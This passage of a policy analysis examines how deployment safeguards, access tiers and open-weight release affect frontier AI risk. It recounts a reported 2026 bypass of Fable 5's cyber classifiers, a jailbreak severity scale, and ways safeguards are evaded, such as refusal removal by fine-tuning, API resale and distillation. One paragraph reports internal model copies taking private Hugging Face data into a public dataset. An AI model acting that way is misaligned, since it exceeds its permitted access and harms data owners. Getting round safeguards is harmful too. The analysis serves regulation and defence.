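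If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the three-month delay disappears and the expected number of attacks climbs back towards 1.9. The developer therefore has to keep paying people to look for jailbreaks after release, and has to fix the safeguards or restrict access before the risk passes the limit. In a simulation with example values, Clymer and colleagues found that the risk passed the limit three months after the safeguards failed completely, because a novice needs time to use the help. They allow the developer one month to respond. A month might be reasonable for a biological weapon, but it would be far too slow for a cyberattack that takes two days.

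The argument is weakest where it depends on human judgement about attackers. If 20 of the 100 people in the example, rather than 10, were willing to continue for six months, the guarded assistant would lead to 0.8 successful attacks a year, twice as many as before. Red-teaming would not reveal this underestimate, because it tests the safeguards and not how persistent attackers are. Clymer and colleagues accept that their model is simple and its inputs highly uncertain. Google DeepMind similarly says in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that testers can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

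The case also covers only the attackers and the kind of attack it describes. Clymer and colleagues consider novices with less than $30,000 to spend. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for the two strongest models would probably cost more than $14,000, which doesn't rule out finding one for less than $30,000. Attacks by a state laboratory or an experienced criminal group would need a separate case. So would an attack that takes only a few answers from the model, since the safeguards would have to fail only a few times.

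Another claim, that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as people can use the model, matters more to a regulator than to the developer. Clymer and colleagues support it mainly with the developer's own procedures. A regulator would have to make those procedures conditions of any credit for safeguards before it could rely on the rest of the argument.

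## Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model under two sets of safeguards

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model under two names. The public got Claude Fable 5, with the company's strongest classifiers, while a small group of vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted. Three days later the US government restricted both versions, and by the end of the month it had let both return. The underlying model and its training compute stayed the same, so the case comes close to a real test of whether safeguards and access should affect a model's legal treatment.

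### Two products from the same weights

Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead, and the user saw a notice. In tests Anthropic published at launch, the classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on hacking tasks. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above all but the most skilled human experts at such tasks.

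Anthropic provided Mythos 5 through Project Glasswing, a programme that gives its best hacking models to organisations defending important software. It also planned to give selected biologists a version with the cyber safeguards but without the biology and chemistry ones.

Before the launch, participants in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for flaws and found no universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic warned at the time that it probably couldn't rule out such jailbreaks.

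### The bypass and the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury Secretary about it on 11 June. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

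An Anthropic source told Axios that officials called at 1 pm the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Late that afternoon, the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, so the order covered Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 pm it had cut off everyone.

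The order also covered Mythos 5, which the bypass alone doesn't seem to explain, since breaking Fable 5's cyber safeguards can at worst give someone roughly what Mythos 5 users already have. Officials were also worried about who those users were. Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos access before Anthropic added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

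| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Public, with strong classifiers | Vetted partners, with fewer safeguards | Anthropic launches both |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone | The government requires licences for foreign nationals |
| 26 June | Still off | Back for a set of US organisations | The government approves those users |
| 30 June | Cleared for public return the next day, with a stricter classifier | Controls lifted; Anthropic still coordinating wider access with the government | The government withdraws its controls |

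*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, while Fable 5 stayed off. For those few days, restricting access to approved users mattered more than having a strong classifier.

### What the two sides disagreed about

Most of the detailed record comes from Anthropic, which had lost its best product while preparing to sell shares to the public. Officials mostly spoke to reporters anonymously.

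Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. It adds that every model the company tested, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. By this account, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

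Officials raised a much more serious concern, that the workaround had opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. They also faulted the company's conduct. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, according to Fortune (2026). A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had never refused a fix and had received no details to act on.

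The published evidence supports Anthropic's view of how serious the reported findings were. It doesn't show what else the technique could have unlocked, because the company's comparison covered only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. A better test would be to try the technique on hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models can't. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities of that kind, but its account includes no results from such a test.

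The complaint about Anthropic's conduct is separate from the question of how serious the jailbreak was. A developer can be right that a jailbreak is minor and still respond too slowly, which matters because a regulator that relies on a classifier also relies on the company to repair it. But if Anthropic's account is right, it was given a 90-minute deadline and no technical details, which was a poor test of how well it repairs its safeguards.

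Anthropic's candour may also have hurt it. The company had called Mythos too dangerous for general release, and *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought Anthropic had made the government's case for it. If regulators use developers' honest statements about a model's risk without safeguards to justify sudden bans, developers will have a reason to make fewer such statements.

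### Why the controls ended

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. That finding would be useful support for the safeguards, though the account of it comes from Anthropic. Because the researchers also rated the old safeguards highly, the new classifier is a weaker explanation for the change of policy.

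*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic separately offered the government early access to future models and their safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

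Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which of these changes had persuaded officials. The classifier and the promises came at the same time, so nobody outside the talks can tell whether either alone would have been enough.

The new classifier flagged more harmless requests, and some routine coding and debugging went to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic didn't say how large the increase was, which a regulator would need to know to judge the repair.

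### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts that officials wanted safeguards nobody could bypass. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a June proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt, so no developer can promise such safeguards. If any bypass were grounds for withdrawing a model, every model would have to be withdrawn, so officials need a way to tell minor jailbreaks from dangerous ones.

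Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, and has four criteria:

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
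| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | One or two tries are enough |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

The sum of the scores gives a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level from CJS-0 to CJS-4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Assessors can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. They might raise it if no fix is likely soon, or if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software.

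Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been severe if it had let a model find the flaw before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would get CJS-0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

The two sides' accounts of the Amazon report lead to different scores on this scale. By Anthropic's account, the capability gain was about zero, so the bypass would be CJS-0 however easy it was to use. By the officials' account, it would score high on both capability gain and breadth. The scale couldn't have settled who was right, but it would have given both sides the same test. It is also convenient for Anthropic, because capability gain, the criterion at the centre of its defence, can end the scoring by itself.

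A regulator that had granted safeguard credit could use the levels to decide when to review the credit. A CJS-1 finding might go into the developer's next regular report. A CJS-3 finding could require a repair within days and a new outside test, and a CJS-4 finding could suspend the credit until testers confirmed the repair. The regulator would also have to rescore a finding if someone published the technique.

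The level shouldn't be the only deciding factor. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more serious in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on CVSS scores, which don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach it.

Measuring capability gain against existing tools also creates a problem for regulators. If a careless developer releases a strong hacking model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of every comparable model become less severe on the scale, even though the public is in more danger. Lower severity is a sensible reason to treat a repair as less urgent, but it would be a bad reason to relax a developer's duties. Clauses that let companies weaken safeguards when a rival does are bad for much the same reason.

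Someone other than the developer should do the scoring. Resilient Cyber compares a scale run by AI companies to software vendors rating their own flaws, and would prefer that a body such as OWASP, a software-security organisation, run it. The Resilient Cyber author helped found OWASP's own AI scoring project. The industry has continued to develop its version. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of use.

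A scale also depends on people reporting findings. Anthropic opened a reporting programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that doesn't require a confidentiality agreement. AI Frontiers praises the programme's openness but notes that it doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons, and that most laboratories exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes.

### The request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day the government approved Mythos 5's return, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies. Quartz (2026) reports that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to stagger the release and that officials were approving access customer by customer. Unlike the order to Anthropic, this was a request, but the order had shown what might follow a refusal.

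OpenAI had presented its safeguards as part of the case for release. In Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), the company says that the strongest version, Sol, was below its Critical level and that it expected the safeguards to limit offensive use. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* describes how officials still restricted the guarded versions as well as those with relaxed safeguards, so better safeguards did not at first lead to wider access.

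OpenAI accepted the preview as a short-term step but said such a process should not become the default, because it kept useful tools from network defenders and others. The restriction did give officials more time to test the model before millions of people could use it. A regulator could keep that benefit and answer much of the objection by announcing a time limit for the preview and which test results would end it.

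### What carries over to a designation

The government changed its treatment of one model several times in three weeks, while the model's training compute stayed the same. Officials can therefore act on safeguards and access without reclassifying the model. They may need to do so for hacking ability, because a new way to bypass safeguards can appear within days of a release.

The case is much weaker evidence that they can do it well. This was an export control, which limits who may use a technology, and it imposed none of the testing and reporting duties that come with a compute designation. Its legal basis is also doubtful. The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story, quotes Lutnick's letter on this risk but adds that export rules do not control remote access, which is how most people use these models.

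The government never published its reasoning. *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (News Times, 2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and had not gone through interagency review. S&P Global (2026) reports that the committee's senior Democrat objected to making major policy through private letters to single companies. The administration was in a separate dispute with Anthropic over military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection, but outsiders can't check his denial without published reasons for the decision.

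Lutnick's terms for lifting the controls resemble the conditional safeguard credit described earlier, since the lighter treatment lasts only while the company keeps its commitments. But the reported terms set no minimum block rate, no limit on jailbreak severity and no deadline for repairs. Anthropic can't tell from them what would bring the controls back, and other developers can't tell how to get the same treatment.

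## How much release mode changes the risk

When the US government restricted Fable 5, Anthropic could cut off every user within hours because they all reached the model through the company's service. In August 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai) published the weights of GLM-5.3, a model with strong hacking abilities. If a government had objected a week later, Zhipu could have deleted the files from its own pages, but not from the computers of people who had already downloaded them.

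### What the developer keeps and gives up

After releasing a model, a developer can limit harm by monitoring its use, banning people who misuse it, fixing safeguards that fail, and withdrawing the model. Publishing the weights permanently removes these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute.

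| Release mode | Watch and ban users | Repair a safeguard | Withdraw the model | What the developer gives up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal only | Yes, if it monitors its own staff and AI agents | Yes | Yes | Outside users who would find faults |
| Vetted partners | Yes, with contracts as well | Yes | Yes | Certainty about who is using each approved account |
| Public interface | Yes, one account at a time | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes, at the cost of its customers | Knowledge of who most of its users are |
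| Downloadable weights | No | Only in new versions | No | Control over every copy that others hold |

The risk changes most in the last row, where the model becomes downloadable. A developer that expands access from partners to the public takes on many more users it doesn't know, but it can reverse the move, and it can apply a better classifier to all users on the same day. If the developer of a downloadable model publishes an improved version, honest users may install it, but an attacker keeps the old one.

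Hosting companies can restore some control. Many people lack the hardware to run a model as large as GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, so they pay a hosting company to run it. That company can monitor its customers and ban those who misuse the model. But an attacker who has enough hardware or uses a less careful host avoids those checks.

### From GPT-2 to structured access

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it for spam and fake news. Over the next nine months it published the weights of four versions, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, while it studied misuse. Before it finished, two recent graduates had trained and published their own copy of the full model, so staging the release gave OpenAI only as much time as outsiders needed to replicate the model.

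OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, and sold access through an interface. In 2022, Toby Shevlane called this general approach "structured access", in which people use a model under the developer's control without getting a copy they could alter. A year later, Irene Solaiman set out a gradient of release with six levels, from fully closed to fully open. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, gives Nvidia's Nemotron models as an example near the open end, since Nvidia publishes the weights and much, but not all, of the training data. For designation, the important point on the gradient is where people can download the weights. Publishing the data as well helps researchers but doesn't affect whether anyone can recall the model.

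Staged release is still used, but over a shorter period. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights only after two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Two weeks is enough to find some urgent software flaws and warn the maintainers, but few organisations could repair all their systems in that time.

### Tiered access and how it leaks

OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws. Approved organisations generally get looser safeguards on a model the public may already have, as with Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

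*Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study of data filtering, suggests another way to build the tiers. A developer could leave dual-use biology (knowledge that serves both medicine and weapons) out of the training data, then give the model access to a database of it only when serving trusted users. Someone who jailbroke the public version would then get much less of this knowledge from it, though the developer would have to keep the database secure.

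A developer can check that an applicant is a real company more easily than it can judge what the applicant will do with the model. A request to find a flaw in a web server looks the same whether the sender means to fix the flaw or exploit it. The applicant's ownership also matters, as the dispute over one of Anthropic's telecommunications partners showed.

A programme that gives access to approved organisations suits banks and large software companies. It is likely to leave out volunteers who maintain widely used code, independent researchers and small hospitals with no security team, all of whom may face the same attackers. If a government has to approve the list, foreign defenders may wait longest for access.

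A restricted release can greatly benefit those who get access. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the partners who got Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. That number overstates how much safer the software became, because finding a flaw is only the first step in repairing it.

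Access leaks first through accounts. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published a warning about attacks run by AI agents, NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen the increase since September. It largely blamed the lower cost of attacks on hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the interface through which other programs use a model.)

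A reseller buys access and sells it to people the developer would refuse or who don't want to give their names. If one account serves 200 such customers, the developer sees a single busy user with oddly varied requests. Banning the account cuts off all 200 at once, but the developer still doesn't know who they are, and the reseller can open another account. Resale thus weakens account bans, which the safety case described earlier relies on to slow attackers down. Buyers of an ordinary account still face the classifiers, so an account from the vetted tier is worth much more to them.

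Approved users can also misuse their own access. If a programme admits 150 organisations and each gives 20 employees access to the model, 3,000 people have it. If one in a thousand is willing to abuse or sell that access, that is three people. Contracts and logs help to find them, but usually only after they have abused or sold it.

Distillation, which copies a model by training another on its answers, is harder to undo. A rival that wants 500,000 answers might spread the requests over 1,000 accounts, so that each sends only 500. Even if the developer bans the accounts, the rival keeps the answers it has already collected.

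A rival can use distillation, which means training its own model on the original's answers, to make a copy that has some of the original's ability but lacks the classifiers that ran beside it. If the rival used the guarded public version, the training data will not include the answers that the classifiers blocked, but general skill at programming or planning will still carry over. Answers from the version offered to vetted users would supply the missing data. Distillation can also make a compute threshold less effective, because training on a stronger model's answers can take far less computation than training the original. The copy might therefore fall into a lower class than the model it imitates, depending on whether the rule counts the computation that produced the answers.

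### What survives once the weights are public

Refusal training mostly fails to protect open-weight models. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, all of which failed against guarded Claude models. Anthropic's comparison deserves some caution because it competes with Zhipu, GLM's developer, but others found much the same with earlier open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the non-profit SaferAI. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers just repeated the request.

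Those testers did not alter the weights. Someone who does can permanently remove the model's refusals, and *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) puts the cost of doing so for GLM-5.3 at about $1,200. That price may deter a teenager, but a criminal group could easily pay it. Once one person publishes an altered copy, everyone else can get it for free.

Leaving knowledge out of training is a longer-lasting safeguard. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They searched the training documents for words common in dual-use biology. In the stricter version, they dropped every document containing at least two of these words, about 8% of the main training set. In a milder version, they ran a small classifier on the flagged documents from the last part of training and restored those it rated harmless. Filtering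 added less than 1% to the training computation, and the filtered models did as well as an unfiltered one on other subjects.

The team then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology. After 10,000 steps, the filtered models still knew much less than an ordinary one. Earlier safeguards added after the main training run had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of dangerous topics. It soon stopped working even when the team fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia text, while filtering remained effective.

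There are good reasons not to rely on this too heavily:

- The whole attack took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which someone could rent for perhaps a hundred dollars or so. A serious attacker could spend a thousand times more.
- Filtered models did well on biology questions when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.
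- The tests were quiz questions about biology, which are a long way from helping someone make a weapon, and the models were tiny by the standards of 2026.

Filtering training data probably works less well for hacking than for biology. A model can be a good assistant without knowing how to make a virus more infectious, but much of the knowledge it needs to attack software is also needed to write and repair software.

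OpenAI tested a weaker kind of filtering in a much larger model. Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it studied how dangerous a capable attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumes an attacker who has strong technical skills and a computing budget of perhaps a million dollars or more, but who could not build such a model from scratch.

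The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it less able. Then they trained it on biology tasks with a web browser, and separately on 264 hacking puzzles with a command line. On one set of questions about biological threats, the public version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered version beat the human experts' score of roughly 20%. A regulator that tested only the public version could not have learned from those questions how much biology the model knew.

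Even so, the altered model did worse overall than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's High level. The extra training hardly improved its hacking, and it failed every time in simulated networks unless the testers gave it hints. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's internal safety group accepted the finding that gpt-oss did not reach High.

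OpenAI had also roughly halved several biology datasets during the main training run. When Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a similar model trained on the full amount, they found no substantial difference in biology. This is compatible with *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on half of the papers on a subject still learns most of the subject. A developer that wants credit for filtering therefore has to show that the model lacks the ability, not just report the share of documents it removed.

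The test can miss risk that builds up through small improvements, and this weakness matters more now than it did in 2025. OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could already do, and concluded that another open model scored about as well on most biology tests. Suppose ten developers ask that question in turn, and each publishes a model three points better than the last. No single release makes a significant difference, but the public ends up with a model 27 points better than the first. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

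Something similar has happened with hacking. Vonk gives Anthropic's figures for a test in which models try to build a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release, succeeded in 56. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

### The case for open weights

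AISI, which documents these risks, also depends on open weights for some of its research, because outsiders can't study the inside of a model they can only reach through an interface. A company can run an open model on its own machines without sending private data to anyone, and its supplier can't alter or retire it. Competition is another benefit. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. (The lower price is just as welcome to an attacker.)

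Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of people whom large companies have little reason to serve. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, and farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open technology. Its examples support keeping light rules on weak models more than they support publishing the strongest ones, because a small speech model poses none of the dangers of GLM-5.3.

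Strong open models also help defenders, as Fasano and colleagues accept. The volunteers and small hospitals that vetted programmes leave out can download GLM-5.3 today. There is also little public evidence of disaster. Nathan Lambert argued on 6 October that the case for banning open models was weaker because, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*).

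About a month gives investigators little time to identify an attack, let alone the model behind it. The NCSC's warning came seven weeks later and lists open models among the causes. But Martin also quotes the agency as saying that attackers were not exploiting new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability. The harm so far seems to come from attacks becoming cheaper and more numerous, and nobody has shown how much of it GLM-5.3 caused.

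In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, weighed these arguments in a study of open weights that Executive Order 14110 had called for. NTIA recommended monitoring open-weight models and keeping the option of restricting them later. It found too little evidence about marginal risk, meaning the danger open weights add beyond what people could do without them, to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out permanently. A ban would also have stopped researchers from gathering that evidence.

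Under NTIA's plan, the government would choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign, and decide in advance how it might respond if a model crosses one. Possible responses include requiring hosting sites to remove certain weights and limiting the public to hosted access. NTIA would start with training compute to find models to examine, but it notes that such measures quickly become outdated. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several tests.

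The decision was sensible on the evidence of 2024, and most of the reasoning still holds. But NTIA considers restrictions most effective before an ability appears in any open model, and hacking ability at the level of GLM-5.3 already has. An American restriction would not have bound Zhipu, and NTIA says that such rules depend on other countries' agreement. Governments may still be able to act first on biology, if they have decided which test results would make them do so. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

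### How long restricted access buys time

NTIA uses the term "policymaking runway" for the time between a closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Restricting a model is useful for roughly that long, since afterwards people can download a similar one.

Several groups have measured how far open models lag behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. The research group Epoch AI uses its own index, and Barry measures the lag in hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI compared models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer attacks against simulated networks. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed one open model in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

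| Measurement | Period | How far open models trailed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, general ability | October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, general ability | From January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI, hacking | Open models of January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
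| Barry, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, best open model | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, best American open model | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |

The figures don't show a steady trend, partly because the gap depends on the day someone measures it. When Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Raschka notes that companies may also have had equally good private models earlier, so a developer that restricts a model from the day it finishes training may have longer before an open model catches up than the table suggests.

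A reasonable estimate of the gap is three to seven months, and American companies have little control over it. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, is about three months further behind than Kimi. If the Chinese labs stopped publishing weights, the gap would roughly double.

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders in April 2026, between four and five months before GLM-5.3 arrived. That head start was long enough for the defenders to find thousands of flaws, but it may not have been long enough to protect everyone who uses the software. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee tested the period after Firefox's makers publish a repair in its source code but before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used these published repairs to produce working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The more flaws defenders repair, the more clues they publish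 for attackers, so they need to spend part of the head start getting updates to users.

A delay of a few months would help much less against biological weapons. A software company can send out a fix in days, but developing a vaccine, testing it and making enough for a country normally takes far longer. For biology, restricted access helps most if it keeps a dangerous ability out of open models altogether, or if governments use the delay to agree on how to keep it out.

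Credit for restricted access should therefore be reviewed regularly, perhaps every three months for hacking. Once an open model matches the restricted one at a particular task, the developer can fairly argue for easier vetting, since refusing an applicant no longer prevents much. It has a weaker argument for ending its monitoring, which can still catch people who choose the hosted model for convenience. An open model that matches the restricted one at hacking may be well behind it in biology, so the review should assess each danger separately.

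### Should a hosted model get a lighter class?

The main argument for putting hosted models in a lighter class is that their developers can fix them after release. Suppose someone publishes a jailbreak that causes 10 units of harm a month. If the developer of a hosted model repairs it within two weeks, the harm is limited to 5 units. On downloaded copies, the harm continues and reaches 240 units after two years, unless defenders adapt or people move on to other models. The harm can differ this much even when both models start with identical weights and safeguards, because a developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. This difference is one of the most important facts about the risk, so regulators should consider it when they designate a model.

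A hosted model with safeguards can still pose more risk than a downloadable one if it has many more users. If 200 million people use the hosted model and one in a million wants to cause serious harm, that is 200 people, and safeguards that stop 95% of them leave 10. At the same rate, a downloadable model with a million users would attract one. This comparison understates the downloadable model's risk, because people with bad intentions will look for a version that never refuses, and hosting companies can also offer the downloadable model to many people. An official still can't assume that a hosted model is safer without knowing how many people use it and how well its safeguards work.

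The release mode can also change in a day if a company earns a lower designation by offering its model through a guarded interface and then publishes the weights. Requiring approval before publication would address this, but it wouldn't prevent the weights from being stolen.

On balance, release mode is a better reason to change a developer's duties than to change the model's class. Hosting a model makes some duties possible, such as watching for misuse and repairing safeguards quickly. If a developer does these well, a regulator can excuse it from other duties that they make redundant. A developer that publishes its weights can't perform the duties that depend on hosting. If the regulator removed them without a replacement, open release would carry the fewest legal duties. The regulator should instead ask for a worst-case test like OpenAI's, in which testers alter the weights to make the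 model as dangerous as they can, and should receive the results before the weights are published.

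## Risks that deployment safeguards do not reduce

A developer that hosts its model can screen every outside user, but a misuse classifier only screens what passes through the service. It doesn't restrict someone who steals the weights, and it often isn't running when the developer's own staff and AI agents use the model, or during training and testing.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows that safeguards on a model's public version may not prevent harm during internal testing. In July 2026, FAR.AI ran automated attacks on the public version and found no universal jailbreak. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in the same month, copies of Sol being tested inside the company took private data from Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and put it in a public dataset. An official who judged OpenAI by its public safeguards would have had no reason to expect this.

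### Theft of the weights

A thief might steal a model's weights by breaking into the developer's network or bribing an employee. The thief can then run the model on their own machines, without the developer's classifier, account checks or logs. The stolen model retains its refusal training, but the thief can cheaply remove it. The danger is similar to an open release, except that at first only the thief has the model, and defenders may not know it has been stolen.

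The better the classifier, the larger the share of the remaining risk that comes from theft. Suppose the public would cause 100 units of harm a year with an unguarded model, and that each year there is a 2% chance of a theft that causes 300 units, which adds an expected 6. A classifier reduces the harm from public use but leaves the expected 6 units from theft unchanged.

| Public misuse blocked | Harm from public misuse | Expected harm from theft | Total | Share due to theft |
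| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 | 6 | 106 | 6% |
| 90% | 10 | 6 | 16 | 38% |
| 99% | 1 | 6 | 7 | 86% |

In the last row, a perfect classifier would remove only one more unit, so the developer should put its effort into security. The security duty now matters most, so a very good classifier is not a reason for the regulator to relax it.

The usual yardstick for security is a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. They identify 38 ways of attacking model weights and estimate which attackers could manage each one, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises the work. They then define five security levels by the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

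| Level | Attackers the developer can probably stop |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Even level 5 security is not guaranteed to stop such operations. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard, describes it as security that "could plausibly thwart" them. Current best practice at frontier developers falls short of level 5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

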